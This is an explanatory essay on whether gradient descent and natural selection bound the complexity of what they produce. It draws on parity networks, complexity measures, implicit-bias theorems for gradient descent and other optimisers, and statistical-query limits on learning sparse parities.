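# Whether gradient descent and natural selection limit the complexity of the mechanisms they produce

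## What it means to bound the complexity of a learned mechanism

Gradient descent sets the parameters of almost every modern neural network. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help organisms reproduce. Both processes improve their products by keeping what performs well, without a plan of the finished product or a direct score for its complexity. Their products include large language models and brains, which are both very complicated. Researchers disagree about whether anything in either process limits how complicated its products can become, partly because "limit" can refer to several different claims.

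An artificial neural network is, in effect, one long arithmetical formula. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a picture, say), and layers of simple units multiply them by adjustable constants called weights, add up the products and pass the sums to the next layer, usually after some small non-linear step such as replacing negative sums by zero. The last layer gives the answer. Training needs a stock of examples and a training objective, or loss, which is a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the downhill direction:

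new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Gradient descent repeats this step, perhaps millions of times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the slopes from a small random sample of the examples at each step. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly as training proceeds.

A network's training objective is distinct from the function the network learns and the mechanism that computes it. The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the mechanism is the set of internal steps that turn inputs into outputs. A circuit is the part of the network that carries out a mechanism researchers have identified. A very simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, can require a very complicated function, and even a simple function can have a mechanism of almost any size.

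### One function, several mechanisms

The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. One mechanism for computing it is a table that stores the right answer for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Another uses exclusive-or, an operation on two bits that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and continues until the 19th exclusive-or gives the parity. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which mechanism had produced them. But the table needs 1,048,576 bits of storage and a single look-up, while the exclusive-or program is a line or two long, keeps one running bit in memory and takes 19 steps in a row (or five rounds, if it combines the bits in pairs and then the results in pairs).

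Networks can compute parity either way. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes the network version of the table, with one hidden unit for each pattern of bits. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) instead connects small exclusive-or networks of three neurons each, using 57 neurons for 20 bits. A network can also count the 1s. In a construction from *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), 20 threshold units switch on when the input holds at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to 20, and a final unit adds their outputs with alternating signs. These outputs cancel in pairs, so the sum is nonzero only if the number of 1s is odd. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) describes a network at most two units wide, but it needs ten layers for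 20 bits.

Trained networks can differ in mechanism too, not just these designs on paper. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) trained on running parity. All 30 were right every time. To find each network's circuit, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the parity. They tested a set by replacing its activity with its activity on another input and checking whether the output changed to match that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In ten of the 30 networks, the circuit changed size during training while accuracy did not change. The experiment shows that equally accurate networks can have different mechanisms, but the spread in circuit size is small, so how much those mechanisms can differ remains open.

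A network may not have a single identifiable mechanism, even when all of it is open to inspection. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then exhaustively searched its possible circuits. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one algorithm passed the strictest causal tests as a description of its computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, and compares it to what biologists call degeneracy, in which structurally different parts do the same job. Measuring a mechanism's complexity therefore requires choosing a description of it first, and the choice can affect the result.

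### Measures of complexity

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Parity has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, and so does the million-entry table, because a short program can print it even though the table itself takes up a lot of memory. Description length also depends on the encoding. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the same hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another, so no fact about which hypotheses are simple holds across all encodings. Switching programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits, which hardly matters for very large objects but matters a great deal for one as small as 20-bit parity.

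*Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) defines a circuit's size as its number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures the number of serial steps, because gates on the same level can operate at the same time. Size depends heavily on which types of gate are allowed. With only AND, OR and NOT gates and a fixed depth d, computing the parity of n bits takes a number of gates that grows exponentially with n^(1/(d−1)). The counting network uses only 21 units in two layers because a threshold unit can compute more than an AND gate can. Parity still takes few gates compared with most functions. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, or roughly 50,000 for 20 bits.

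The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, for example by the sum of their squares. The rank of a layer is the number of independent combinations of its inputs that it responds to. Both depend on the particular weights, whereas sensitivity depends only on the function they compute. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. For parity on 20 bits, every flip changes the output, so the sensitivity is 20, the highest possible, whatever mechanism computes it. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) uses parity as an example because it can be computed by a very short C program but is about as far from smooth as a function can be. A learner biased toward short programs would find parity early, while one biased toward smooth functions would avoid it.

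One can calculate the figures below for the mechanisms themselves by hand. They assume threshold units and connection weights of plus or minus one, and the last column excludes the thresholds.

| Mechanism for 20-bit parity | Units | Layers in series | Rank of first layer | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table, one unit per input pattern | 1,048,577 | 2 | 20 | 22,020,096 |
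| Counting, with alternating signs | 21 | 2 | 1 | 420 |
| Tree of 19 exclusive-ors | 57 | 10 | 10 | 114 |

The look-up table does badly on every measure except serial steps, where it ties for the fewest. Of the other two mechanisms, counting takes fewer units and layers, but the tree has much smaller weights. A claim that training prefers "the simpler mechanism" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure of complexity.

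### The argument from indifference

One can argue that a simple objective puts no ceiling on the complexity of the mechanisms that meet it. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same loss on any set of examples. Selection on performance therefore can't favor the 21-unit counter over the million-unit table. Extra tissue increases the amount of food an animal needs, but a network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications whatever it computes. A short training rule need not produce a simple mechanism either, since most of what the mechanism contains comes from the data. And wherever a complex mechanism performs better than a simple one, reducing the loss favors the complex one.

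*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the internals of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, contains a well-known statement of the comparison with evolution behind this argument. Lindsey and colleagues observe that evolution has simple principles but spectacularly intricate products, and that language models likewise come from simple training algorithms but contain mechanisms that "appear to be quite complex". They use this observation about how the products look to explain why interpretability researchers might borrow from biology. They do not make the much stronger claim that nothing limits the complexity.

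In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) objected to the comparison because natural selection shapes the brain's architecture and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule and only adjusts weights inside an architecture that engineers have picked. Evolution may have produced very complicated learning rules, in which case its success is poor evidence for what a simple one can do. Steven Byrnes broadly agreed in a reply, but noted that another school of thought (he named Steven Pinker) gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. The objection is a good one against reasoning from organisms to networks, but it does not affect the point about the loss, which does not depend on biology.

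However, the loss alone does not determine which mechanism training produces. The starting weights, the architecture, the step size and the noise in SGD can favour some mechanisms over others with an identical loss. Researchers call such a preference implicit regularisation when it comes from the training procedure rather than the objective. Weight decay adds an explicit preference, because it penalises a sum of squares of 22 million more than one of 420. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) finds that networks with the same input-output mapping can differ in their sensitivity to noise, so disturbances may also favour robust mechanisms over fragile ones.

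The opposing view builds on that gap, holding that learning favours simple solutions so strongly that this bias limits what will ever appear inside a network. On this view, training would in practice never reach a million-entry table for parity. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a prominent version of the idea from the debate about why networks that fit their training data perfectly still do well on new data. In that version, the algorithm is supposed to favour the simplest of all the models that fit.

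Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves one of the strongest statements on this side. It concerns looped networks, which apply the same block of layers over and over, with weights of a fixed precision δ. Write K(f) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, and ‖θ‖ᵖ for the sum of the p-th powers of the sizes of the weights (p = 2 gives the sum of squares). For the smallest weights with which such a network can compute f,

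‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. Small weights and short programs then amount to nearly the same thing, and a network at the exact optimum of a well-chosen weight-decay penalty compresses its data about as well as the best short program would. But the theorem describes the best weights in existence and, as Musat acknowledges, leaves out the dynamics of training, so it does not tell us whether gradient descent gets anywhere near them. It also fixes no maximum. A task that demands a larger K(f) simply gets larger weights.

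### Four claims under one word

In the weakest sense, training bounds complexity if it arrives more often at the simpler of the solutions that fit the data. This preference can only operate when more than one solution fits, so researchers test for it by training many networks on data that several functions fit. They record which functions the networks learn, using a measure of simplicity fixed beforehand. They also need a baseline, since most settings of the weights may compute simple functions even before training. A harsher test uses data that no simple function fits. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of images with random ones, and popular networks fitted them almost perfectly. Any preference for simplicity those networks had did not prevent them from learning a complex solution when no simple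 one was available.

A limit on reach is the stronger claim that gradient descent does not reach a mechanism in any feasible number of steps, even though the mechanism would fit in the network and score well. Theorists distinguish an architecture's nominal capacity, which is everything it could express, from its effective capacity, which is what the training procedure can attain. The evolutionary counterpart would be an organ that works well when complete but has no viable intermediate stages. For parity, anyone can write down the 57-neuron network by hand, but whether training will find it is the subject of a large body of theory. A theorem covering all runs below a certain length would be good evidence of a limit on reach. Repeated failures to learn a function that hand-set weights compute are weaker evidence, because another step size or a wider network might have succeeded, and a single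 success would refute the claim for that set-up.

A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, so it can store at most bW bits. A table that assigns an arbitrary bit to each 20-bit input takes 1,048,576 bits, so storing it requires at least 65,536 weights of 16 bits each, whatever the training method. Researchers can estimate how much of this capacity training can actually use by making networks memorise random facts. A storage limit bounds description length but not running time, because a short program, or a small network run in a loop, can take an enormous number of steps.

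The last claim concerns the information that a learner receives, which may be far less than it could hold. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A thousand labelled examples therefore cannot settle an arbitrary table of 1,048,576 entries, and more than a million of them would remain guesswork. The same thousand labels are ample for a rule. Suppose the learner knows that the answer is the parity of some subset of the 20 bits and has only to discover which. There are 2²⁰ subsets, so 20 bits of information pick one out, and a little over 20 random examples will normally supply them. (Extracting the answer from those examples by gradient descent is, again, a matter of reach.)

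Bengio and LeCun give a biological case, which goes back to LeCun and Denker in 1992. They argue that if every way of connecting the fibres of the optic nerve to the brain were equally likely, the genome would not have enough bits to encode the right one, and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. The arithmetic is doubtful, because putting a million fibres into a specified order takes about 18.5 million bits, and a genome of three billion base pairs has a raw capacity of about six billion. Still, arbitrary wiring takes far more information to specify than patterned wiring. Real optic fibres keep their neighbours, and concentrations of nerve growth factor can specify that arrangement with very little information. To show that received information limits a product, then, one has to compare the number of bits supplied by the data, or by the births and deaths of each generation, with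 the number the product contains. Whatever the architecture of a network or the chemistry of a growing embryo contributed must first be subtracted from the second number.

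## Theorems on which solution gradient descent prefers

A network with two weights is small enough to train by hand, and its training already favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The network sends an input x along two parallel connections with weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its output is (w₁ + w₂)x. Suppose the data call for an output of 3 when the input is 1. The squared error is then

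(w₁ + w₂ − 3)²

which is zero for any two weights that add up to 3. All such pairs compute the same function, multiplication by three, but by different mechanisms. With weights of (1.5, 1.5), each connection carries half the signal. With (101.5, −98.5), one connection carries a large positive signal and the other cancels most of it.

The slope of the error with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 3), so every step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, and w₁ − w₂ never changes. From a start at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.6, 0.6) and the second to (0.96, 0.96), and after a dozen steps both weights are within 0.01 of 1.5. From (100, −100), the sum of the weights also starts at 0 and rises to 3 in the same way, but the difference of 200 remains, so training ends at (101.5, −98.5). The extra 100 and −100 cancel in the sum and don't affect the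 error, so gradient descent never removes them.

Small starting weights avoid the problem because they leave almost nothing to cancel. Weight decay removes the cancelling part during training. If the objective includes a penalty of 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²), the difference between the weights shrinks by 0.2% per step. Shrinking it from 200 to 0.01 takes almost 5,000 steps, hundreds of times longer than fitting the data. The penalty also pulls the sum slightly below its target, to about 2.985.

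### Smallest weights and widest margins

The same argument covers any linear model with more weights than examples, as long as the loss is squared error. The gradient from each example is a multiple of its input vector, so training can only add linear combinations of the inputs to the starting weights. The weights do not change in any direction perpendicular to all the inputs. Only one exact fit is a linear combination of the inputs. Any other exact fit equals that one plus a vector perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras it has a larger sum of squares. Gradient descent from the origin therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. From any other start, it ends at the exact fit nearest to that start.

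Minimum-norm solutions tend to spread a job over many weights, so a small norm does not mean few parts. In the two-weight network, (3, 0) uses only one connection but has a sum of squares of 9, while (1.5, 1.5) uses both and has a sum of squares of 4.5.

Sorting examples into two classes is a different problem, because the usual losses never reach zero. The logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score the model gives to the correct class. Once every score is positive, doubling all the weights doubles the scores and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without end and only their direction matters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction for linear models. They proved that after t steps the weights are

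w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows at most like ln ln t

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. The boundary that ŵ defines is the one with the maximum margin, meaning that it lies as far as possible from the nearest example. Their theorem requires data that some linear boundary separates perfectly, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, and a step size below a bound that depends on the data. It holds for any starting point.

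The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. An example with a score of 20 contributes about 1/22,000 as much to the slope as one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the slope, and the weights line up with a combination of those examples. The loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights.

But convergence is extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. They used this to explain why training can keep improving a classifier long after it gets every training example right. Slow convergence also means that the starting point, which stops mattering in the limit, can still matter after any practical amount of training.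 Suppose the two-weight network has to classify its single example instead of fitting a number, again starting from (100, −100). The difference between the weights still stays at 200, and their sum grows like ln t. With a step size of 0.5, the second weight would need more than 10⁸⁶ steps to reach zero.

### Low rank, and the failure of norms

In matrix completion, the learner is given some entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films, and must fill in the rest. Any table is a sum of simple patterns in which each entry is the product of a number assigned to its row and a number assigned to its column. When the patterns are in their standard form, their strengths are the table's singular values, and the table's rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A low-rank table can be described with fewer numbers. For example, a rank-one table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns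 takes 2,000 numbers to specify, instead of a million.

Suppose we write the table as a product of two matrices and train both by gradient descent on the known entries, which amounts to training a two-layer network with no non-linear step. The matrices can be large enough to represent a table of any rank, and nothing in the loss penalises rank, but training often finds a low-rank table when the matrices' entries start near zero. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent converges to the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that match the known entries. They proved this in restricted settings and supported it with experiments.

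Arora and colleagues then studied products of three or more matrices in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They found that Gunasekar's restricted proof extended to any depth, which suggested that the nuclear norm might be the right measure for deep products too. In experiments, however, factorisations consistently did better than direct minimisation of the nuclear norm, apparently because they had a stronger bias towards low rank. They doubted whether any norm could describe the effect.

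*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a small counterexample in which the solution with lower rank has a much larger nuclear norm. Six entries of a four-by-four table are known, two of them equal to 1 and four equal to 100. One way to fill the gaps uses only 1s and 100s, and has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400. Another takes the outer product of (1, 100, 1, 100) with itself, which has rank one but puts 10,000 into four of the gaps. Its nuclear norm is 20,002, about 50 times as large. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, goes to the rank-one table when it starts infinitesimally close to zero.

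Razin and Cohen went further in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020). They proved that in some natural completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows towards infinity as training fits the data, while the rank essentially falls to its minimum. This can happen with a two-by-two table whose off-diagonal entries are 1, whose lower right entry is 0 and whose upper left entry is unknown. Every exact completion has determinant −1, but about half of all random starts have a positive determinant, and gradient flow from a balanced start cannot change its sign. With a positive determinant, the table can approach an exact fit only if the unknown entry grows without limit as the lower right entry shrinks. When the unknown entry reaches 1,000, one singular value is about 1,000 and the other about 0.001, so the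 table is almost exactly of rank one.

The later overview *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) suggests that minimisation of rank may be a more useful interpretation than minimisation of a norm. The learned table here has a short description but enormous entries, which is a problem for using the size of the weights as a general stand-in for simplicity.

### Learning one component at a time

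The results so far concern where training ends, but during training, networks with two layers of weights tend to pass through simple solutions before reaching complicated ones.

Take a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The mapping it has to learn splits into separate components, each with a strength s. To learn a component, the network needs a first-layer weight p and a second-layer weight q whose product is s. The slope for each weight includes the other weight as a factor, so p changes at the rate q(s − pq) and q at the rate p(s − pq). If p and q start equal they stay equal, and their product u = pq obeys

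du/dt = 2u(s − u)

A small u therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches s. From a starting value u₀, it reaches half of s at the time

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

If two components have strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, they are half learned after about 1.33 and 3.45 time constants (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). When the strong component is 99% complete, at about 2.1, the weak one has reached 6% of its final strength, so a network that stopped training then would compute something close to a rank-one function. By 5.8 both components are within 1% of full strength and the function has rank two. Gradient descent learns the components in order of strength, but it learns both, so the order does not limit the function's final rank.

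The order comes from multiplying the layers together. A single layer of weights trained on the same data from zero follows dw/dt = s − w and learns half of every component at the same time, t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With multiplied layers, starting from one millionth instead of one thousandth delays the two half-learned times to 2.49 and 6.91 and roughly doubles the gap between them.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to other kinds of network. A resting point is a setting of the weights at which every slope is zero, and a saddle point is a resting point from which some directions still lead downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. Zero weights are the obvious example in a two-layer network, since each layer's slope has the other layer's weights as a factor. Zhang and colleagues proved that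 a wide network also contains the resting points of every narrower network of the same kind. If a unit is copied and its outgoing weight is divided between the original and the copy, the wider network computes the same function and its slopes are still zero. Under mild conditions, the resting points of a network too narrow to fit the data become saddle points in a network wide enough to fit it.

Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients, for the same reason as the two connections at the start of this section, so they remain identical and act as one unit. A network of a hundred units can therefore behave like a network of one. When the initial weights are small, training tends to approach a saddle that corresponds to one effective unit, where the loss hardly changes for a while. It then moves towards a saddle with two effective units, and so on until the network fits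 the data. If these saddles were minima, training could stay at one permanently, and the order of learning would limit what the network learns.

Simplicity here means having few effective units, and what counts as a unit depends on the architecture. During training, linear networks gain rank, while ReLU networks, which replace negative sums with zero, gain kinks, the places where the function bends. Convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, gain detectors. Models based on self-attention, which language models use to combine information from different words, gain attention heads.

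The data set the order of learning in linear networks, as in the example with strengths 3 and 1, but in linear self-attention the order depends largely on the random starting weights. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², so a small lead grows into a large one. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger reaches 1 at time 499, when the other has only reached about 0.002. Extra heads narrow the gaps between starting values, and simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed that adding heads shortens the plateaus, whereas extra width had little effect on linear networks.

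Zhang and colleagues specify conditions under which the steps disappear. Large random starting weights usually lie far from the special settings where multiple units act as a single unit. A linear network learns all the components in its data together if they have equal strength. Networks built on the smooth function tanh develop rank-one weights early, but probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general. The results on resting points hold for deep networks, but the analysis of movement between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic.

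Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analyse the first plateau in deeper networks with smooth activations. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale. Let Γ be the strength of the overall linear correlation between the inputs and the target. Up to constants, the time to leave the neighbourhood of zero is 1/Γ when r is 1, ln(1/ε)/Γ when r is 2, and 1/(Γ εʳ⁻²) when r is 3 or more. With ε at 0.001 and Γ at 1, these formulas give about 7 units of time for two small layers, a thousand for three and a million for four.

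They also found that when the network has a single output, all the features of the target contribute to one growing signal and leave the saddle together, so the first escape need not happen feature by feature. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that the best direction of escape is biased towards low rank, with the largest singular value in layer ℓ at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. The guaranteed bias is mild in practice, since the factor is only 2 in the sixteenth layer.

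### The choice of optimiser

Most people train large networks with a variant of gradient descent rather than the plain rule, and a different rule can reach a different solution. For example, if both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, plain gradient descent solves 2w₁ + w₂ = 3 by moving w₁ twice as fast as w₂. A second rule uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves both weights equally. A third, coordinate descent, moves only the weight with the steepest slope.

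| Update rule | Final weights | Sum of squares | Largest weight | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Sign of the slope | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Steepest weight only | (1.5, 0) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rule finds the solution that is smallest by its own measure. The same pattern holds for linear classifiers. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the sum of the squared weights, and Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent maximises it relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its slopes. It behaves much like the sign rule, and for linear classifiers it maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute weight.

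In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that gradient flow and the sign rule (Adam without its running averages) can learn different functions from the same data. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on data in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. The best boundary between these classes is bent. They proved that gradient flow aligns every unit with the horizontal axis and produces a straight boundary that ignores vertical position, whereas the sign rule produces a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. Under some conditions on the clusters, the bent boundary makes fewer errors. The proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed second layer and a simplified loss, but they also report that Adam did better than SGD on six benchmarks in which a misleading feature predicts the label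 during training.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to about 1. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. In this version, all the components grow at the same speed, and one of strength s is complete after a time proportional to √s. A component of strength 1 is therefore complete after 1 unit of time and one of strength 3 after 1.73 units, whereas gradient descent completes the stronger one first.

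Both optimisers end with the same function in that example, but they end with different functions in another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues. The researchers built a linear network with seven kinds of input, seven kinds of output and a shared middle layer, and trained it on 14 of the 49 possible pairings, all of which follow the same simple rule. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly. SGD also gave correct answers on unseen pairings, and its middle layer had approximately rank 4, the minimum for the task. Simplified Muon in effect memorised each training pairing separately. It failed on the unseen pairings, and its middle layer had a considerably higher rank.

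SGD's simpler solutions are not always better. Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon and reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, but when the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. SGD favours whichever feature is stronger in the data, which may be the misleading one.

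An optimiser's preference can depend on how it is implemented. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), Muon maximises a margin defined by the largest singular value of the weights if it equalises the singular values of its updates exactly. In practice, Muon equalises them only approximately, and the paper examines when it loses this preference.

### Estimates in working networks

An effect like the one in the two-weight example also occurs in real image classifiers. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten categories, and varied the scale of the network's starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate (step size) and batches of 128 images, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. But its accuracy on new images ranged from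 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data left that spread essentially unchanged.

Adam and Muon reduced the spread to about 4 percentage points under the same conditions. With SGD itself, a learning rate ten times higher combined with an explicit penalty on the weights cut it to 0.3 points, and a standard well-tuned recipe removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that dependence on the starting point is a property of the whole training procedure. Their main measure is accuracy on new images, so their results show that the starting point can determine which of several solutions that fit the training data a network reaches, but not how complicated each solution is.

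Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the hidden preference directly in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. If training stops where the loss still has a slope, one can calculate the penalty that would have cancelled that slope exactly. Suppose we train the two-weight network from zero and stop after two steps, at (0.96, 0.96). The slope of the error for each weight is −2.16. A penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) has a slope of 1.92λ there, so λ = 1.125 cancels the error's slope, and full training with that penalty would have ended at the same weights. After ten steps, the equivalent λ is only about 0.012. Early stopping therefore acts like weight decay, with a weaker effect the longer training runs.

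For larger networks, Rudoler and colleagues choose a family of possible penalties and fit its coefficients to the slopes by computer. The method recovered explicit penalties they had added, reproduced the known effect of early stopping, and estimated the weight penalty implicit in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. But it can only find penalties in the family the researcher proposes, and it separates candidates poorly when their slopes are nearly parallel. A good match does not prove that the estimated penalty would reproduce the original network, so they recommend retraining with that penalty as a check. The estimate measures the strength of a particular preference, so it would not reveal that a network favours short programs unless someone could write "short program" as a penalty with a slope.

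### Ties and ceilings

Most of these theorems assume that many settings of the weights fit the data, and they identify the one that training reaches. The complexity of that solution therefore depends on what is needed to fit the data. If the two-weight network has to multiply by 3,000 instead of 3, gradient descent from zero ends at (1500, 1500), which are the smallest weights that fit but are a thousand times larger than before. If a fully observed table has full rank, gradient descent on its factors ends, if run long enough, with a product of full rank.

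A tie-breaking theorem can still provide a relative bound. If a linear model has an exact fit whose squared weights sum to B, gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, will end at a solution whose squared weights sum to B or less, however many weights the model has. This rules out unnecessary complexity such as the cancelling signals at the start of this section. No theorem described here guarantees this for nonlinear networks in general, so we can't conclude that training on 20-bit parity must avoid the million-entry table.

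The order of learning can limit a model's complexity when training is short. In the two-layer linear network with a start of 0.001, components of strength 0.2 are less than half learned after 10 time constants. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the final model lacks anything that has not emerged when the computing budget runs out. This limit weakens as the budget grows, and after 20 time constants the same components are more than half learned.

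*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where simplicity can override performance, not just break ties between solutions that perform equally well. The networks in this paper receive random noise in their weights, as well as gradient updates, throughout training. If such training runs forever, the probability of each function depends on how well it fits the data and on the volume of weight settings that compute it. (The learning coefficient, a measure from Bayesian theory, formalises a related idea.) With a weight penalty that shrinks to nothing, this volume factor favours low rank in linear networks. In ReLU networks it can overwhelm the loss, so that nearly all the probability goes to networks whose output is close to zero, which Portilheiro and colleagues call "heat death". The result assumes an infinitely long run and uniform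 noise, which differs from the noise in SGD, so it is weak evidence about how complex a network can become in an ordinary training run.

Theorems about which fitting solution gradient descent prefers also do not guarantee that training finds one. Rawal and DeWeese's escape times require Γ to be above zero, meaning that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, and the parity of two or more random bits has none. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, show that a very small network can compute the parity of a few bits when the relevant bits are known, but finding those bits from noisy gradients can require a far wider network.

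## Theorems on which functions gradient descent and evolution can reach

The parity of a few chosen bits is easy to describe, but gradient descent can take extremely long to find it. Suppose each input has n = 50 random bits and the label is the parity of k of them, but the learner does not know which k. There are 19,600 possible subsets if k is 3 and about 10.3 billion if k is 10. As in the earlier case of 20 bits, a few dozen random labelled examples are enough to determine the right subset, so all of the difficulty is in searching for it.

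Some methods, such as Gaussian elimination, avoid the search. Each example gives a linear equation in 50 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and elimination solves 60 such equations in roughly 150,000 elementary operations. But it needs the individual examples, and it fails when some of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent usually works with averages over many examples, which contain very little information about the right subset.

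### Why near misses earn nothing

If a one is written as −1 and a zero as +1, the parity of the chosen bits is their product. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and a learner guesses x₁x₂x₄, which has two of the three bits right. Multiplying the label by the guess gives x₃x₄, since the repeated bits cancel. That product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so the guess is right exactly half the time, the same as a guess with no correct bits. In mathematical terms, different parities have zero correlation with each other (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

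The same fact limits what a gradient can reveal. If f is the network's output, y the label and w one of the weights, the slope of the average squared error is

2 × average of (f × ∂f/∂w) − 2 × average of (y × ∂f/∂w)

Only the second term involves the label. It measures the correlation between the label and ∂f/∂w, a function of the input. The parities are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem any function's squared correlations with them add up to at most that function's average square. If the average square is 1 and there are 10.3 billion candidate parities, the typical correlation is at most about 1/101,000. An average over m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation that small takes about 10 billion examples. For k = 3, the figures are 1/140 and about 20,000 examples.

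### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns turned this kind of argument into a general theory in the 1990s. In statistical query learning, the learner asks for the average, over all the data, of any quantity it can compute from an example and its label, and receives an answer accurate to within a fixed tolerance. It never sees individual examples. If it is restricted to correlational queries, it can ask only how well a function of the input correlates with the label. When the inputs are uniformly random bits and the label has two values, this restriction makes no real difference, because every query splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that is a correlation.

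With a tolerance of 0.1, zero is an acceptable answer for every candidate parity whose correlation with the queried function is below 0.1. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so at most 100 parities can have a larger correlation, and each query eliminates at most 100 candidates. A learner that keeps receiving zeros needs about 200 queries when k is 3 and about 103 million when k is 10. Barak and colleagues give the general bound as on the order of nᵏ queries.

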